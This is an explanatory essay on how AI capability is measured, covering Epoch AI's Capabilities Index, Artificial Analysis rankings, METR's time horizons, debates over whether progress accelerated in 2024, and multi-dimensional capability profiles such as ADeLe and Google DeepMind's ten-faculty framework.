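The main advantage is that the scale stays useful after its benchmarks become too easy, which Epoch AI says tends to happen within one to three years. Benchmarks can also be too hard to separate models. The original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, although GPT-2 was much better. Easy benchmarks can separate the early models and hard benchmarks can separate the recent ones, while the models in between link the two groups. Epoch AI can therefore keep an old benchmark in the index after the best models have mastered it, whereas Artificial Analysis has to drop it.

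The method relies on a strong assumption, that each model has only one ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false and say they adopted it for simplicity. They also found that some scores differed from the formula's predictions in ways that looked systematic. On SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers took this as weak evidence that the two developers had different priorities.

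The fit gives some benchmarks more influence than others, although nobody at Epoch AI sets the weights by hand. For a model in the middle of a benchmark's range, the influence of its score is roughly proportional to the squared slope divided by the squared noise. If WeirdML and ARC-AGI were equally noisy, one ARC-AGI score would count for as much as seven WeirdML scores. If a benchmark tests an unusual skill and its scores are only loosely related to scores on other benchmarks, it will tend to have a shallow slope or a lot of noise, and so have little influence. The ECI therefore reflects what most of its benchmarks have in common. If Epoch AI added a dozen coding benchmarks, the scale would shift towards coding.

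A second assumption is that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve, apart from its position and steepness. On a benchmark made half of school arithmetic and half of research mathematics, scores would climb to 50%, stay there while models improved a great deal, and then climb again. No single S-curve has that shape, and models at the two ends of the plateau would look equally capable on that benchmark. Mistakes in an answer key can also stop scores from reaching 100%. Hardly any model does well on a new benchmark at first, so nearly all its scores come from the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think the fit probably overestimates its difficulty.

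### What happens to a specialist

Epoch AI warns that a specialist model may get a low ECI, and the formula shows why. Suppose five benchmarks each have a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and a model scores 88% on the coding benchmark and 27% on each of the other four. Its coding score alone would give a capability of 2, and each of the other scores would give −1. The least-squares fit to all five scores gives −0.44, which corresponds to the model's average score of 39%. A model that scores 50% on every benchmark gets a capability of 0 and ranks higher, although it is much worse at coding.

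Something like this may have happened to DeepSeek Coder 33B, a model built for programming. Its ECI is 95.6, just below that of LLaMA-7B, a general model that came out eight months earlier and has about a fifth as many parameters. Both estimates are rough, with intervals nearly 20 points wide.

A specialist can also get a score that is too high. The fit uses only the benchmarks a model has taken, so if testers gave a maths specialist only maths benchmarks, its general score would measure only maths ability. Epoch AI's rule about four usable scores doesn't prevent this, because all four could be in mathematics.

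Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale, which partly restores the profile that a single number loses. Epoch AI explains that if a model has a maths index of 160 and a general ECI of 155, it does as well at maths as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160, but less well elsewhere.

### Different tests, different leaders

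These separate indices can reverse the general ranking. Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra has a general ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 has 164. On software engineering, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. GPT-6 Astra's general lead comes partly from mathematics, where it set a record of 170. The two-point gap in the general index is fragile because new results change the whole fit. Epoch AI's October newsletter listed Fable 5.1 at 166.

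Artificial Analysis unintentionally ran a near-experiment on this in September 2026, when it changed its tests twice while the leading models stayed the same. Its *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the scores from before the changes, and its announcement of version 4.3 gives the scores from after them.

| Model | Version 4.1.1 (3 September) | Version 4.3 (later in September) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 |
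| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 |

The harder tests lowered all three models' scores, but by different amounts. GPT-6 Astra had been level with GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind Fable 5.1. Afterward, it was six points ahead of Sol and level with Fable 5.1.

The first four points of Astra's lead over Sol appeared on 4 September, when Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, which had become too easy, and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf. Astra beat Sol on both new tests, but given their weights and the current conversion for Elo ratings, this would explain only about one point. The rest must have come from Artificial Analysis changing the weights of older tests and regrading some of them.

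Artificial Analysis had good reasons for the changes. It wanted more realistic tasks, and it raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 20% to 45% to make it harder for developers to train for the tests. If practice on public tests raised Sol's earlier score more than Astra's, the new ranking is more accurate, but we can't tell from the totals alone whether it did.

Artificial Analysis also publishes indices for particular professions, which weight abilities by how often each profession needs them, as described in its *Capability Indexes Methodology*. Claude Fable 5 led all six industry indices covered in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*. Below the top tier, the rankings of models including Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2 varied by industry.

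In November 2026, even first place depended on the choice of tests. Claude Fable 5.2 led both the ECI, with a score of 174, and the Artificial Analysis index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names GPT-6.2 Astra as the other model at the top of the ECI. But GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a new benchmark of 206 tasks described in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026).

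Kan and colleagues chose eleven fields in which they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design, biology, finance and quantitative trading, and deliberately left out industries such as government and real estate. This is reasonable for tracking the most advanced models, though an economist studying employment would probably choose differently. They also call GPT-6.2 Astra bad at software engineering. Software engineering is only one of their eleven fields, whereas coding makes up a quarter of the Artificial Analysis index, which may partly explain why the two rankings have different leaders.

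## Whether equal steps on the scale mean equal progress

If the best score on a capability scale rises by 8 points in one year and 15 in another, people often conclude that progress was nearly twice as fast in the second case. That conclusion is valid only on an interval scale, and Epoch AI treats the ECI as one. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and a steeper trend means faster progress.

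In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that nobody has an interval scale of AI capability, on which equal steps would mean equal progress. Getting from a score to capability takes two inferences, one from the score to whatever the test measures and another from that to what people care about. Rough inferences are enough for a ranking, but saying how much better one performer is than another requires both to be almost exact. For example, a pupil who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets 4, but nobody would call her 50% better.

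### Where the gaps come from

The sizes of the gaps on the ECI depend on the S-shaped (logistic) curve that Epoch AI assumes between capability and score. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, this curve makes an improvement from 27% to 50% equal to about 1 unit of capability, and one from 88% to 98% equal to 1.9. If scores instead rose in a straight line with capability until they reached 100%, the second improvement would be less than half as large as the first. Lewis points out that when Ho and colleagues tried a straight line of this kind, it fitted their data practically as well as the S-curve did.

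He considers this a fairly minor problem, because a different curve would mostly change the gaps between neighbouring models and leave the long-run picture alone. He is more worried by the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape. Statisticians can drop this assumption and assume only that scores never fall as capability rises, but then the scores determine only the order of the models, not the size of the gaps between them. Suppose three successive models have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3, so that progress is steady. Relabel them 1, 2 and 4, and redraw each benchmark's curve so that a model at 4 gets the score that a model at 3 got before. The predicted scores are all unchanged, but the second step is now twice the size of the first.

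Researchers could also make the stricter assumption that every test has the same slope. If that held, a one-unit gain on the capability scale would multiply the ratio of right answers to wrong ones by the same factor on all of them. This would be a true interval scale, but it would measure success at answering benchmark questions, which may not rise in step with capability. The ECI is not an interval scale even in this sense, because its slopes differ between tests. With Epoch AI's slopes, a ten-point gain roughly doubles the ratio of right answers to wrong ones on WeirdML and multiplies it by eight on ARC-AGI.

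The gaps don't always match people's impressions either. Ho and colleagues found that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although the earlier step impressed many people more. They suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later step feel smaller, or that sparse data made the early estimates unreliable. If modelling assumptions set the gaps, as Lewis argues, there was little reason to expect them to match how impressive a model seems.

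### How a time horizon works

METR's time horizon looks like a way out, because minutes form a ratio scale. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined it as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It averages the times of those who succeed, and relies on estimates for tasks without good timings. Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits this curve to its results:

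P(success) = σ(α(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is how long the task takes a human, *h* is the model's horizon, α is a slope and σ is the logistic function from the ECI formula. The chance of success is therefore 50% when *t* equals *h*. If α is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the formula simplifies to *h*/(*h* + *t*). A model with a one-hour horizon would then complete 67% of half-hour tasks and 33% of two-hour tasks. It would complete 80% of 15-minute tasks, so its 80% horizon would be 15 minutes.

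The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is also an average over tasks on which results vary widely. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

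METR's formula is almost the same as the ECI's, with log *h* in place of capability and log *t* in place of difficulty. METR measures difficulty by timing the tasks, whereas Epoch AI has to infer it from the scores. Every model takes the whole set of tasks, so the number it completes nearly determines log *h*, and the horizon is close to an exponential function of the raw score. Lewis estimates that the horizon doubles with each additional 6% of the tasks that a model completes.

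The spacing of the tasks helps explain that figure. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, a range of nearly 16 doublings. If METR had spread the tasks evenly over those doublings, each doubling would contain about 6% of them. A model that mastered the tasks between one and two minutes long would then gain about 6 points and add one minute to its horizon, while mastering those between four and eight hours long would earn the same 6 points but add four hours.

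METR timed people independently and found that success falls off with the logarithm of their times, so it did not simply choose this result. Lewis suggests that the exponential may still be a fact about people, because the time someone needs may grow exponentially as a task gets harder for her. An adult who has memorised the times tables answers in a second what a child works out in a minute, and a mathematics student may solve in an hour what would take that adult weeks of study. METR's engineers were about ten times faster than its contractors on tasks taken from METR's codebase. Some of that gap must come from knowing the code, but it does show that the length of "a two-hour task" depends on who is doing it.

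### One version step against all earlier progress

In Lewis's example, if capability were proportional to the horizon, the single version update from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 would be a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes, so the update added 426 minutes, which is more than Opus 4.5's entire horizon.

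On a logarithmic scale, the same step is about 1.3 doublings. GPT-2's horizon was about half a second to three seconds, so Opus 4.5 was already 12 to 15 doublings ahead of it, and the update added roughly a tenth to that lead. This is much closer to how most people would describe the two models.

The example uses an especially large step and imprecise numbers. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.5 was 289 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to more than 20 hours. On the 80% horizon, the step is only 40% as large as all the growth before it. Better data wouldn't remove the oddity, though, because anything that doubles every six months grows more in its latest seven months than in its entire earlier history. Money in a fast-growing account does the same, and nobody finds that absurd. The argument therefore shows that capability, in the ordinary sense of the word, can't grow in proportion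 to task length, not that METR has mismeasured task length.

Taking logarithms may not be enough to make the steps equal either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, but rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

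### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The argument bears on the well-known finding that AI progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. METR's horizons also began growing about 40% faster in October 2024. Both changes came around the time of the first reasoning models, when developers were relying more on reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts.

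The early part of the ECI trend is uncertain. In the data that Epoch AI published with the finding, the interval for GPT-4's score from March 2023 runs from about 115 to 133. That range equals more than two years of progress at the earlier rate.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the finding more rigorously. The researchers used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index fitted to several maths benchmarks, and one fitted to WeirdML. They fitted eight kinds of trend to the data up to a given date and compared how well each predicted later models. They also prepared the data in four ways, one of which stops a burst of releases from looking like faster progress.

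Progress accelerated on three of the four measures. Two straight lines described this best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise rate. A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, WeirdML. It allows models only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools, conditions developers had not been training for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

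### A sharper test or a turned axis

Lewis proposes that the change may come from the tests. He found that benchmarks released since 2024 average about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones. Without the penalty on extreme values in Epoch AI's fit, the ratio is about 2.

The same improvement in capability raises scores more on benchmarks with steeper curves, so Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's slope to correct for this. The correction assumes that the curves otherwise have the same shape. If they don't, some of the extra rise in scores may appear in the index as extra capability.

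New benchmarks can also change which abilities the index measures. Many of those released since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. Suppose reasoning improves by a constant 12 points a year and all other abilities by a constant 4. An index that is one-quarter reasoning will rise by 6 points a year. If new benchmarks make it three-quarters reasoning, it will rise by 10, which is two-thirds faster, even though no ability is improving any faster. This is the problem of measurement invariance that made the Flynn effect hard to interpret. It can arise only because the abilities improve at different rates, which a single number does not show.

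METR's test suite may have a similar join, between short tasks and long ones. The shortest quarter of the tasks are mostly single actions that take a person seconds, and most of the rest are longer projects. If a project requires ten actions in a row, raising a model's success rate on each action from 90% to 95% raises the share of projects it finishes from 35% to 60%. Long tasks therefore magnify small improvements. Lewis found that METR's trend bends at about the point where models have mastered the short tasks. If he is right, the acceleration in the ECI isn't independent confirmation of the acceleration in the time horizon, because both measures moved to sharper tests of reasoning at about the same time. His account also fits the exception, WeirdML, which was one fairly blunt benchmark throughout.

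Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because the same pattern would appear if he were wrong and Epoch AI's fit had corrected perfectly for benchmarks becoming sharper. The pattern could also arise because most of the models tested are recent. They score near the floor or ceiling of a benchmark that is much too hard or too easy for them, and the fit then gives that benchmark a shallow slope. Older benchmarks tend to be too easy, so they are more likely to get shallow slopes. Lewis also chose 2024 as the dividing line, and he did not refit the index using only older or only newer benchmarks. He thought that with data this sparse, the added noise alone could make an acceleration vanish from such a test.

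Some of the other evidence favours a real acceleration. The maths index sped up too, and its axis can't have turned from other subjects towards mathematics. It could have turned within mathematics, though, from competition problems to research problems, and its one benchmark from before 2024 is 30 to 40% less sharp than the later ones. Fithian's result also supports a real acceleration. Ho and colleagues' conversion between their scale and METR's gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023 and o1 a horizon of about 46 minutes in December 2024, so the leading models were crossing the easy stretch before METR's trend sped up. Correcting for that would make the earlier progress look slower and the acceleration larger, although Fithian's measure of difficulty also rests on a statistical model.

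Models probably began to improve faster at mathematics and coding in 2024. It is much less clear whether they did so in general, and Epoch AI doesn't insist that they did. It warns that the three accelerating measures are concentrated in fields where a computer can check the answers, which makes those fields natural targets for reinforcement learning.

Changing the tests can also alter a published trend. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. Yet *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post about the update, puts the pace after 2024 at tenfold a year, compared with about threefold a year before, and calls this the most relevant news in the update.

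### What the objection leaves standing

Rankings are still valid without an interval scale, as Lewis himself accepts. He also thinks people can compare gaps without one when the gaps differ greatly in size. Most people would agree, for instance, that the gap in how democratic countries are is larger between the United States and North Korea than between the United States and Iceland, though they couldn't say how many times larger. By the same reasoning, it is safe to say that AI improved more between 2020 and 2025 than in the last month of 2025.

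Another reply is that several measures agree. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models with known horizons to fit a conversion from their capability scale to horizon, then tested it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks that had enough data. Epoch AI estimates that the horizon doubles for about every 5 ECI points gained. At that rate, 8 points a year means a doubling every seven and a half months, and 15 points a year means one every four months. METR's early estimates were a doubling every seven months, possibly shortening to four in 2024.

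The ECI's straight line and METR's steep curve show nearly the same trend on different scales, since linear growth on the ECI corresponds to exponential growth on METR's measure. This agreement is good evidence that both track something real, but it can't establish which scale is the right one.

METR's researchers claim less for their numbers than many of their readers do. A main author on the original paper, writing for METR (2026) in January, said he had no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He stood by the slope of the long-run trend, which is much more reliable. If the contractors were all twice as slow as they should have been, every horizon would be twice as long, but the doubling time would be the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could shift horizons by a factor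 of 2.3 in either direction, but never changed the doubling time by more than 10%.

An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. In January, METR had only estimated, not measured, how long most of its longer tasks take humans. METR researcher Tom Cunningham pointed out that if those estimates were systematically too long or too short, METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that better contractors had attempted the harder tasks, which would create a related bias.

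Time also has a practical meaning, since employers pay for work by the hour. A model that can do tasks twice as long might be about twice as useful. But METR's author denies that doubling the time horizon doubles the work people can automate. Even if a model needs help half as often, its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work, and was 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks.

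Lewis considers economic measures such as revenue the least bad option, because people already know why they care about them. A commenter on his post agreed that revenue was a nice number, but pointed out that if the trend continued, Anthropic would earn as much as the rest of the world economy in about three years. Revenue is on a ratio scale, so its units are equal, but that doesn't make its trend safe to extend.

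### The pace in late 2026

METR's latest update (Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026) used much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), it found that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. METR also tested models on some work that is harder to grade. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The 3.6-month doubling time therefore describes progress on tasks with checkable answers.

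Earlier that month METR had made a bolder claim about pace, estimating that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Part of the evidence was a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The wide range is appropriate, but even a narrow one would depend on each point on Anthropic's scale representing the same amount of progress.

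Each instrument can support some statements about pace without an interval scale of capability.

| Instrument | What it supports | What needs further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One benchmark | Scores on these tasks rose faster this year than last year | The ability behind the scores grew faster |
| ECI | The best models are ahead of last year's, and the index has risen faster since April 2024 | General capability is growing nearly twice as fast |
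| Time horizon | The length of checkable software tasks that models can do is doubling every few months | AI is becoming exponentially more capable, or is improving as fast at work that requires judgement |

Lewis recommends replacing the general question with narrower ones wherever possible. Someone who wants to know whether AI is becoming a serious cybersecurity risk could track the number of incidents, the price of insurance and models' results on hacking tests. These measures all have flaws, but their units mean something to the person asking.

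## How capability profiles are built

Tracking several abilities instead of one requires deciding which abilities to include and how to measure a model on each. Researchers have done this in three ways. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab fitted a statistical model to benchmark scores and derived the abilities from the fit. Google DeepMind took a list of faculties from psychology and proposed testing each of them. For ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels), researchers rated what thousands of questions demand, then used a model's right and wrong answers to estimate how much of each demand it can meet.

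### Axes fitted to scores

The Lab's model, from September 2026, extends the formula behind the ECI from one ability to four. Each test-taker has four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. Each benchmark has four positive loadings, *a*₁ to *a*₄, which set how much each ability counts on that benchmark. The expected score is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × σ(*a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ + *a*₃θ₃ + *a*₄θ₄ − *d*)

where *d* is the benchmark's difficulty, σ is the logistic function and *c* is the score that pure guessing would earn, such as 25% on an exam with four options per question.

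The fit produces four unnamed axes. To name them, the Lab looked for benchmarks that load on one axis and hardly at all on the others. It also included people as test-takers, in nine tiers from average adults to committees of experts, to compare them with models on each axis.

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | The best models in late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT, which are abstract or visual puzzles | Probably above average adults, below experts |
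| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | Chemistry and biology questions from WMDP and GPQA, and FrontierMath | Above every human tier |
| Agentic Capabilities | GBAEval, the Remote Labor Index and SWE-Bench Pro, which involve long tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy QA | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other old question-answering tests | Unknown, because none of them has taken the tests that define the axis |

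The same models are ahead of committees of experts on one axis and behind individual experts on another.

### Six scores for four abilities

The Lab's table was only 6% full, so the Lab had to estimate four abilities from about six scores per test-taker. Epoch AI's 2025 table was about 19% full, and Epoch AI had to estimate only one ability per model. With data as sparse as the Lab's, many combinations of abilities and loadings explain the scores equally well. For example, if two abilities usually rise together, the fit can attribute a benchmark to either one and predict nearly the same scores.

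The Lab therefore added two assumptions. One was its partial ordering of the human tiers, which it applied to every axis. The other was that each new release in a family of models, such as Claude Opus, probably improves on the one before, and improves more if more time has passed between them. Clear evidence of a step backwards can override this second assumption. With neither assumption, repeated runs split between two different sets of axes, and adding the human ordering alone did not fix this. With both, every run produced the same four axes. When the Lab tried three axes, the runs split again.

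If a recent model has few scores, its position on an axis depends partly on the assumption that new releases improve, which makes that position weaker evidence of progress. Epoch AI avoids this problem in the ECI by leaving release dates out of the fit.

There is even less evidence about people. On the hardest problems in MATH, a competition mathematics benchmark, the score for skilled generalists (40%) comes from one computer science PhD student who does not especially like mathematics, and the score for experts (90%) comes from one student with three gold medals from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The score for average humans on VPCT comes from three volunteers. On two tests of professional work, in finance and law, the figure for a committee of experts is the rate at which experts agreed with each other.

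Even with both assumptions, four of the ten final runs placed the human tiers differently from the other six, although both placements fit the scores equally well. On the agentic axis, the four runs put people 2.7 units lower on average, a very large difference given that the Lab normally leaves a model out of its forecasts if the standard deviation of its estimated ability is more than a third of a unit. On the puzzle axis, the best models are above average adults in six runs and below them in four. Only the science axis is almost unaffected. The Lab bases its headline results on the six runs, but the split does not mean they have a 60% chance of being right, because a run's result can depend on its starting point.

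Still, four axes predict missing scores much better than one. The Lab estimated the probability that each version would give each actual score if that score were left out of the fit, then added up the logarithms of these probabilities. On this measure, four axes with both assumptions beat one axis by about 1,000, with a standard error of 33. They beat four axes without the assumptions by only about 107, so most of the advantage comes from the extra axes. They also beat three axes by 191.

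The gap of 1,000 probably overstates how much four axes help with AI models alone. For this comparison, the Lab fitted the one-axis version to all its benchmarks, including the eight it normally removes because people find them easy. One axis was bound to do badly on those. The comparison is also about filling in missing scores in the existing table, which is easier than predicting a new model's scores on a new kind of task.

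### Whether strengths offset weaknesses

In the Lab's formula, a high ability can make up for a low one, because the expected score depends only on the weighted sum. Psychologists call such a model *compensatory*. *Misspecifying non-compensatory as compensatory IRT* (2025) defines a *non-compensatory* model as one where no skill can stand in for another. Such a model usually calculates a chance of success for each skill and multiplies the chances together.

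Suppose a task needs programming and chemistry equally. A specialist is three units above the required level in programming and three units below it in chemistry. An all-rounder is exactly at the required level in both. Their chances of success depend heavily on the rule for combining the two abilities.

| Rule | Specialist | All-rounder |
|---|---|---|
| Compensatory sum | 50% | 50% |
| Soft minimum | 9% | 50% |
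| Product of separate chances | 4.5% | 25% |

The soft minimum is a compromise that Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) use in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*. For each ability the task needs, they calculate a margin *m*, the model's ability minus the demand. They then combine the margins as

−(1/τ) × log(average of e^(−τ*m*))

and put the result, plus a constant, through the logistic function. When τ is close to zero, the formula gives the average margin, so strengths offset weaknesses fully. When τ is very large, it gives the smallest margin, so the weakest ability decides everything. The table sets τ to 1 and the constant to zero.

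Prunty and colleagues also set τ to 1. They simulated 20 AI systems with known profiles, tried to recover the profiles from the simulated answers, and chose the value at which the worst-recovered ability was recovered most accurately. They did not show that real tasks work this way, and they leave the question of how strengths and weaknesses combine in real tasks to future work.

The rule matters most for models with uneven abilities. A compensatory profile gives the specialist and the all-rounder the same predicted chance of success, even though the specialist can hardly do the chemistry. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) similarly argues that averaging scores across domains can exaggerate a system's general competence when one of its basic faculties is weak.

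The Lab also tried a non-compensatory version, which never converged, and a mixed version, which converged only under heavy constraints and made worse predictions. Benchmark totals can match the compensatory formula even when strengths don't offset weaknesses, so these results don't establish that they do. Suppose half the questions in a benchmark need only programming and the other half need only chemistry. The programming specialist will get 95% of one half right and 5% of the other, which makes 50% overall, exactly as the compensatory formula predicts, even though its programming skill didn't help with any chemistry question. To learn whether a model could carry out a dangerous project that needs both skills, researchers have to look at its results on individual tasks that need both.

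### Ten faculties from psychology

Google DeepMind's framework, by Burnell and colleagues, uses ten faculties as its dimensions, fixed before anyone has tested a model. Eight are meant as building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these. The framework concerns what a system can accomplish, whatever mechanism it uses.

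Evaluators would first give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that developers can't train on them, and an independent party should check them. They should also vary in format, because a system may be good at multiple-choice questions without being good at the faculty they are meant to test. Next, a large sample of adults would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, the evaluators would calculate what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty, and those ten percentages would form its profile.

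Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the human sample. That is true for each faculty taken separately, but it may not hold for all ten together. If people's scores follow normal distributions and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, roughly as human mental tests do, a system just at the median on everything would beat only one person in eleven on all ten faculties. The other ten would each beat it on at least one. By contrast, if a system scored at the 99th percentile on every faculty, at most 1% of people would beat it on any given one, so at most 10% would beat it on one or more, and it would be ahead of at least 90% of people on all ten.

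Percentiles also distort the pace of progress. If nearly all adults score between 90 and 95 on a memory test, a system that improves from 89 to 96 moves from the bottom of the human range to the top by gaining only seven points. Once it has passed everyone in the sample, further improvement doesn't show. The profile can therefore show when a system overtakes people, but it tracks progress poorly when the system is far behind or far ahead of them.

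The framework is still a plan, and the profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems. The main obstacle to profiling real systems is a shortage of tests. When Burnell and colleagues announced the framework in March 2026, they launched a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. These five faculties make up half the profile and had the largest gaps in testing.

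### Rating what each question demands

ADeLe works with existing benchmarks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines 18 scales for rating a question, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. Eleven scales cover abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds. Five cover fields of knowledge. The last two rate how unusual the question is and how long it takes, which can make it harder without requiring more skill. A separate percentage records how hard the answer is to guess.

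The researchers had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. To check the ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 50 questions for each scale and discussed their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good agreement.

Fifteen models then answered the questions. To measure one ability, such as knowledge of natural science, the researchers kept only the questions on which no other demand had a higher rating. They plotted each model's success rate at each level of demand, fitted an S-shaped curve and read off the level at which the model would succeed half the time. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, that level was 4.3. It got 62% of these questions right. If the set had contained hundreds of copies of each hardest question, the percentage would have dropped below 40%, but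 the estimated ability would have stayed at 4.3.

The estimate also doesn't depend on which other models the researchers tested, which is an advantage over fitted scales and axes, where adding new models can change the results for old ones. In ADeLe profiles, larger models mostly know more, while reasoning models gain more at logic, at picking out relevant information and, apparently, at understanding other minds. The finding about other minds rests on only about 300 questions.

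A profile of levels can also clear up some disputes. Cambridge Judge Business School's article on the *Nature* study, *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), says that researchers who disagreed about whether AI can reason had been using tests of very different difficulty. A model that handles level 3 logic but not level 5 will pass a level 3 test and fail a level 5 test.

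The levels are less reliable than they look. Zhou and colleagues wanted each level to mean the same thing on every scale, so they adopted a rule of thumb that about one person in 10 can answer a question at level 2, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. Yet they suggest that the Sally-Anne test, which most children can pass by about the age of five, might be level 4 for understanding other minds. In the test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it.

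It is also unclear what kind of scale the levels form. Zhou and colleagues treat them as a ratio scale, on which level 4 demands twice as much as level 2. Prunty and colleagues, who adapted the method, assume that each level multiplies the difficulty by about 2.7, so level 4 is about seven times as difficult as level 2. Both choices are conventions, so ADeLe is still open to Lewis's objection that nobody knows whether equal steps mean equal progress.

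High scores need particular caution because the benchmarks contain few questions at level 5 and hardly any above it. To fit the curves, the researchers assumed that every model's success would fall to zero at level 20, and they gave this point half of the total weight. The assumption makes little difference to the estimated ability of a model that already fails most level 4 questions, but it partly determines the estimate for a model that still gets most level 5 questions right. The most accurate model in the study was OpenAI's o1, from December 2024. Current models are much stronger, so the problem will be worse for them.

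### Predicting success on new tasks

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the demand ratings could predict which questions a model would get right. For each of the 15 models, they trained a simple statistical predictor on the ratings and the model's past results. They compared it with two predictors that used the text of the questions. One was a language model they trained for the task, and the other used averaged *word embeddings*, lists of numbers representing the meanings of words. The figures below give the chance that a predictor scores a question the tested model got right higher than one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

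| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Questions from unseen tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Questions from unseen benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

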